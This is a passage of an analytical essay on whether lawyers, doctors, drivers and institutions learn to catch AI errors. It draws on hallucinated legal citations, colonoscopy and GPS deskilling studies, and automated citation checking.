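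Hallucinations in legal filings may have recently started to decline. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database held 2,334 cases from around the world by November 23, 2026. The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth.

The latest drop is smaller than it looks, because the 117 cases cover only 54 of the quarter's 92 days. At the same pace, the full quarter would have about 200. Charlotin also keeps adding older cases to the database. At the end of December 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712. Excluding cases from 2026, the current total is 944, about a third more. The counts for recent quarters could grow by a similar amount.

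Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools. If he is right, lawyers have fewer invented cases to catch and may not have become any better at catching them.

The earlier rise doesn't prove that lawyers learned nothing either, because they were also using AI more. Hicks cites a survey in which 96 percent of summer associates, the law students who work at firms between terms, used AI at work in 2026, up from 80 percent a year before. Nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write. If that number doubled while decisions about invented cases rose by half, the rate per AI-assisted filing would have fallen by a quarter. Judges and opposing lawyers have probably also become more alert to fakes, which would raise the number of decisions without any change in what lawyers file.

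Charlotin states on the database's front page that it tracks only decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it leaves out the larger number of fakes that no court discussed. Three researchers looked for those fakes in millions of American filings from 2015 to 2025. Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) reproduces their summary, which reports no spike in invalid citations after chatbots arrived. Roughly 6 percent of citations were defective in every year, including the years before chatbots, when only people could have made the mistakes.

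This puts the problem in proportion, but it isn't evidence that lawyers check AI's work well. If AI had added one fake to every 1,000 citations, the total would have risen from about 6 percent to 6.1 percent, which would be hard to notice. The researchers also found it very difficult to tell a citation invented by AI from a human mistake.

Many people in the database may have no chance to learn from their own mistakes. Of the 1,492 American entries that Vaquill AI counted, 885 involved people representing themselves, who may never file another brief. Lawyers do file again, and Garner, in *Bryan Garner on the discipline of getting caught*, thinks that a lawyer who has paid a penalty is unlikely to skip the check next time. That sounds right, although he notes that no survey tracks how carefully lawyers check. But the count won't fall much unless lawyers also learn from penalties that other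 people paid, and the published decisions often don't identify the product at fault. The database lists the tool as unidentified or merely implied in 466 of the 587 entries involving lawyers, so a lawyer who reads the decisions might keep trusting a product that had caused several of the mistakes.

### When using a machine weakens the skill to check it

To adapt, people must keep the knowledge that lets them notice errors. Bainbridge worried that operators would lose this knowledge for lack of practice. Researchers have recently tested this concern in colonoscopies, in which a doctor searches the bowel for growths that might become cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the screen during the procedure.

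Sánchez describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers. It covered only colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before the centers introduced it and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of the 795 procedures before and 22.4 percent of the 648 after. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

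If AI caused the drop, a few months of routine use made experienced doctors noticeably worse at working alone. They would then presumably miss more of the growths that the AI missed, making more omission errors as they got used to the AI. But the study did not assign AI at random. Different patients may have come in during the later months, or doctors may have used AI on the cases where they expected to find something.

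A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a growth at least 5 millimeters across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
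|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Their rate afterward looks higher than before, but the difference nearly disappears once the analysis accounts for which doctor did each procedure. The experienced doctors hardly changed at any stage.

For all 13 doctors in the Norwegian trial, the odds of finding a growth after AI were 0.95 times the odds before, with a confidence interval from 0.82 to 1.11. This estimate allows for differences between doctors but not between patients. The Polish estimate, which did adjust for other factors, was 0.69. That is below the Norwegian interval, so a loss of that size seems unlikely in the Norwegian group, though a smaller one is possible. The Norwegian trial is the better evidence because it followed the same doctors according to a plan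 and had more than three times as many procedures, but it is not decisive, because some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last stage. The Polish doctors were also working in centers where AI was still in routine use, and it may be harder to search without AI when it is available for the next patient.

For drivers, the relevant skill is remembering where things are. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) asked 50 regular drivers in Montreal about their lifetime use of GPS and tested them in virtual mazes. In one maze, some paths had an object at the end. Participants could find it again by learning where each path lay relative to mountains and other landmarks, or by learning a simple rule, such as going left at the pyramids. The researchers then changed which paths appeared together,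 so that the rules failed. People with more GPS experience did worse on such tests of spatial memory.

Thirteen of the drivers came back about three years later. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime showed a steeper decline. Dahmani and Bohbot think GPS caused the decline, partly because the heavier users' reliance on it did not stem from feeling that they had a poor sense of direction.

Thirteen people is a small sample for that conclusion. They were the ones the researchers could still reach, and they estimated years of GPS use from memory. People whose spatial memory was getting worse for some other reason may also have turned to GPS more. *How is GPS used?* cites other studies in which people who depended more on GPS reported a poorer sense of direction, so cause and effect may run both ways.

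Dahmani and Bohbot cite several experiments in which people who followed GPS along a route learned less about that route than people who used a map or had no aid. A driver whose spatial memory is still excellent could follow the app to the airport 20 times and not know where the terminal is. But people can learn an area while using navigation, as the Chinese couriers who described giving it up had done.

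### Rarer errors and changing models

As AI improves, users encounter fewer errors, and the remaining ones are harder to spot. The Axios article *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) warns that people might stop checking altogether once AI is right often enough.

People could take much longer to learn to catch a chatbot's errors if the errors are rare and plausible. Suppose an office worker gets 20 answers a day from a chatbot. If 1 answer in 20 is wrong and the worker notices half of the errors, the worker notices one every two days and soon learns what to look out for. If a better chatbot is wrong once in 1,000 answers, and its errors are so plausible that the worker notices only one in ten, the worker notices one every 500 working days, or about once in two years.

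The worker is still much better off with the better chatbot. Unnoticed errors fall from one every two days to about one every 56 days, so the average error would have to do about 28 times as much harm to cancel out the gain. That could happen in some jobs. In a draft contract, for example, an obvious blunder might take a few minutes to fix, while a plausible one that goes unnoticed until a lawsuit might cost millions.

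Errors in legal filings seem to be becoming harder to catch. Calvert (2026) notes in *A Ceaseless Struggle* that courts increasingly see false quotations and false statements of what a real case decided. Hicks cites tests of AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that the client did not need to give up, or dropped good arguments from earlier filings. A lawyer can find out in a minute whether a case exists, but has to read it to find out whether it supports the argument, and only someone who knows the client's position will notice a needless concession.

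Garner thinks the crude errors were useful while they lasted, because a lawyer who opens a case to confirm that it exists can easily check what it decided too. He compares the effect to speed cameras, which make drivers careful for as long as they keep catching people, and doubts that the habit of checking will survive once the errors become hard to spot. The silent-alarm experiment gives his doubts some support, because its participants went on checking only for the kind of failure they had met.

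Frequent updates make it even harder to learn from experience. In two years our office worker's chatbot will probably have changed several times, and the worker may learn little about the current model from the one error they noticed. Even professional testers have trouble keeping up. When Anthropic published a comparison of its own coding agent with OpenAI's in August 2026, it warned in a footnote that OpenAI had released a new version of one feature the week before, which could change the results.

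What people learned about an older version of a machine can lead them to trust a newer one too little or too much. A lawyer who learned in 2023 that chatbots invent cases might still refuse to use one for research it now does better than a junior colleague. The same lawyer might confirm that every case a chatbot cites exists, but not check how it describes them, and file a brief that misstates half of them.

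The harm that people do while learning also depends on the job. A few trips to the cargo site do a driver little harm. A pilot who shuts down the wrong engine may not get another chance, and a doctor may never find out about a missed cancer. Much of the harm falls on clients and patients rather than on the person who is learning.

### Whether institutions can learn instead

One reply is that individuals don't have to adapt if institutions do, because an institution's staff encounter far more errors than any one person. If 1,000 people work with the better chatbot in the example, together they receive 20 wrong answers a day and notice two. Someone who collected reports of the errors they noticed would have about 40 within a month, enough to see which kinds of question the chatbot gets wrong and warn everyone.

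Courts and publishers have begun to adopt measures that do not depend on a lawyer having been caught citing an invented case before. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new court rule requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately. It also discusses how legal databases now mark invented cases that appear in real decisions. Product changes, such as Anthropic's decision to stop asking users to approve every command, also do not depend on a user's earlier mistakes.

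Software can do part of the checking. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested whether AI could find planted citation errors in a set of 1,300 excerpts from briefs. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that a system using GPT-5, which newer models have since surpassed, could search legal databases and the web and found every nonexistent case and 84 percent of the passages that misrepresented what a case said. The system also found more than ten mistakes that lawyers had made in briefs from before chatbots existed.

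A court that ran every brief through such a system could eliminate nearly all invented cases, even if lawyers had not become more careful. About one in six misrepresentations would still get through, and lawyers who knew about the check might read their own citations less closely. People would be relying on a second machine to catch the first one's errors, as with the traffic light for doctors.

Institutions can be slow to adapt as well. Vaquill AI reports that the Fifth Circuit considered a rule requiring lawyers to certify their use of AI but decided against it. In scientific publishing, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and found a sharp rise in references to papers that do not exist. It conservatively estimated that AI invented 146,932 of the references from 2025. Journals and preprint servers had caught only a fraction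 of them.

An institution also learns only from the errors it finds out about. The child-welfare staff in Allegheny County overrode many wrong scores without realizing that the program had a fault, so they had nothing to report. Axios cites a March 2026 paper on service workers who passed on AI-written material without checking it, mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. Uber could have corrected the airport route for every driver at once, including those who had never been there, but only after finding out that it was wrong.
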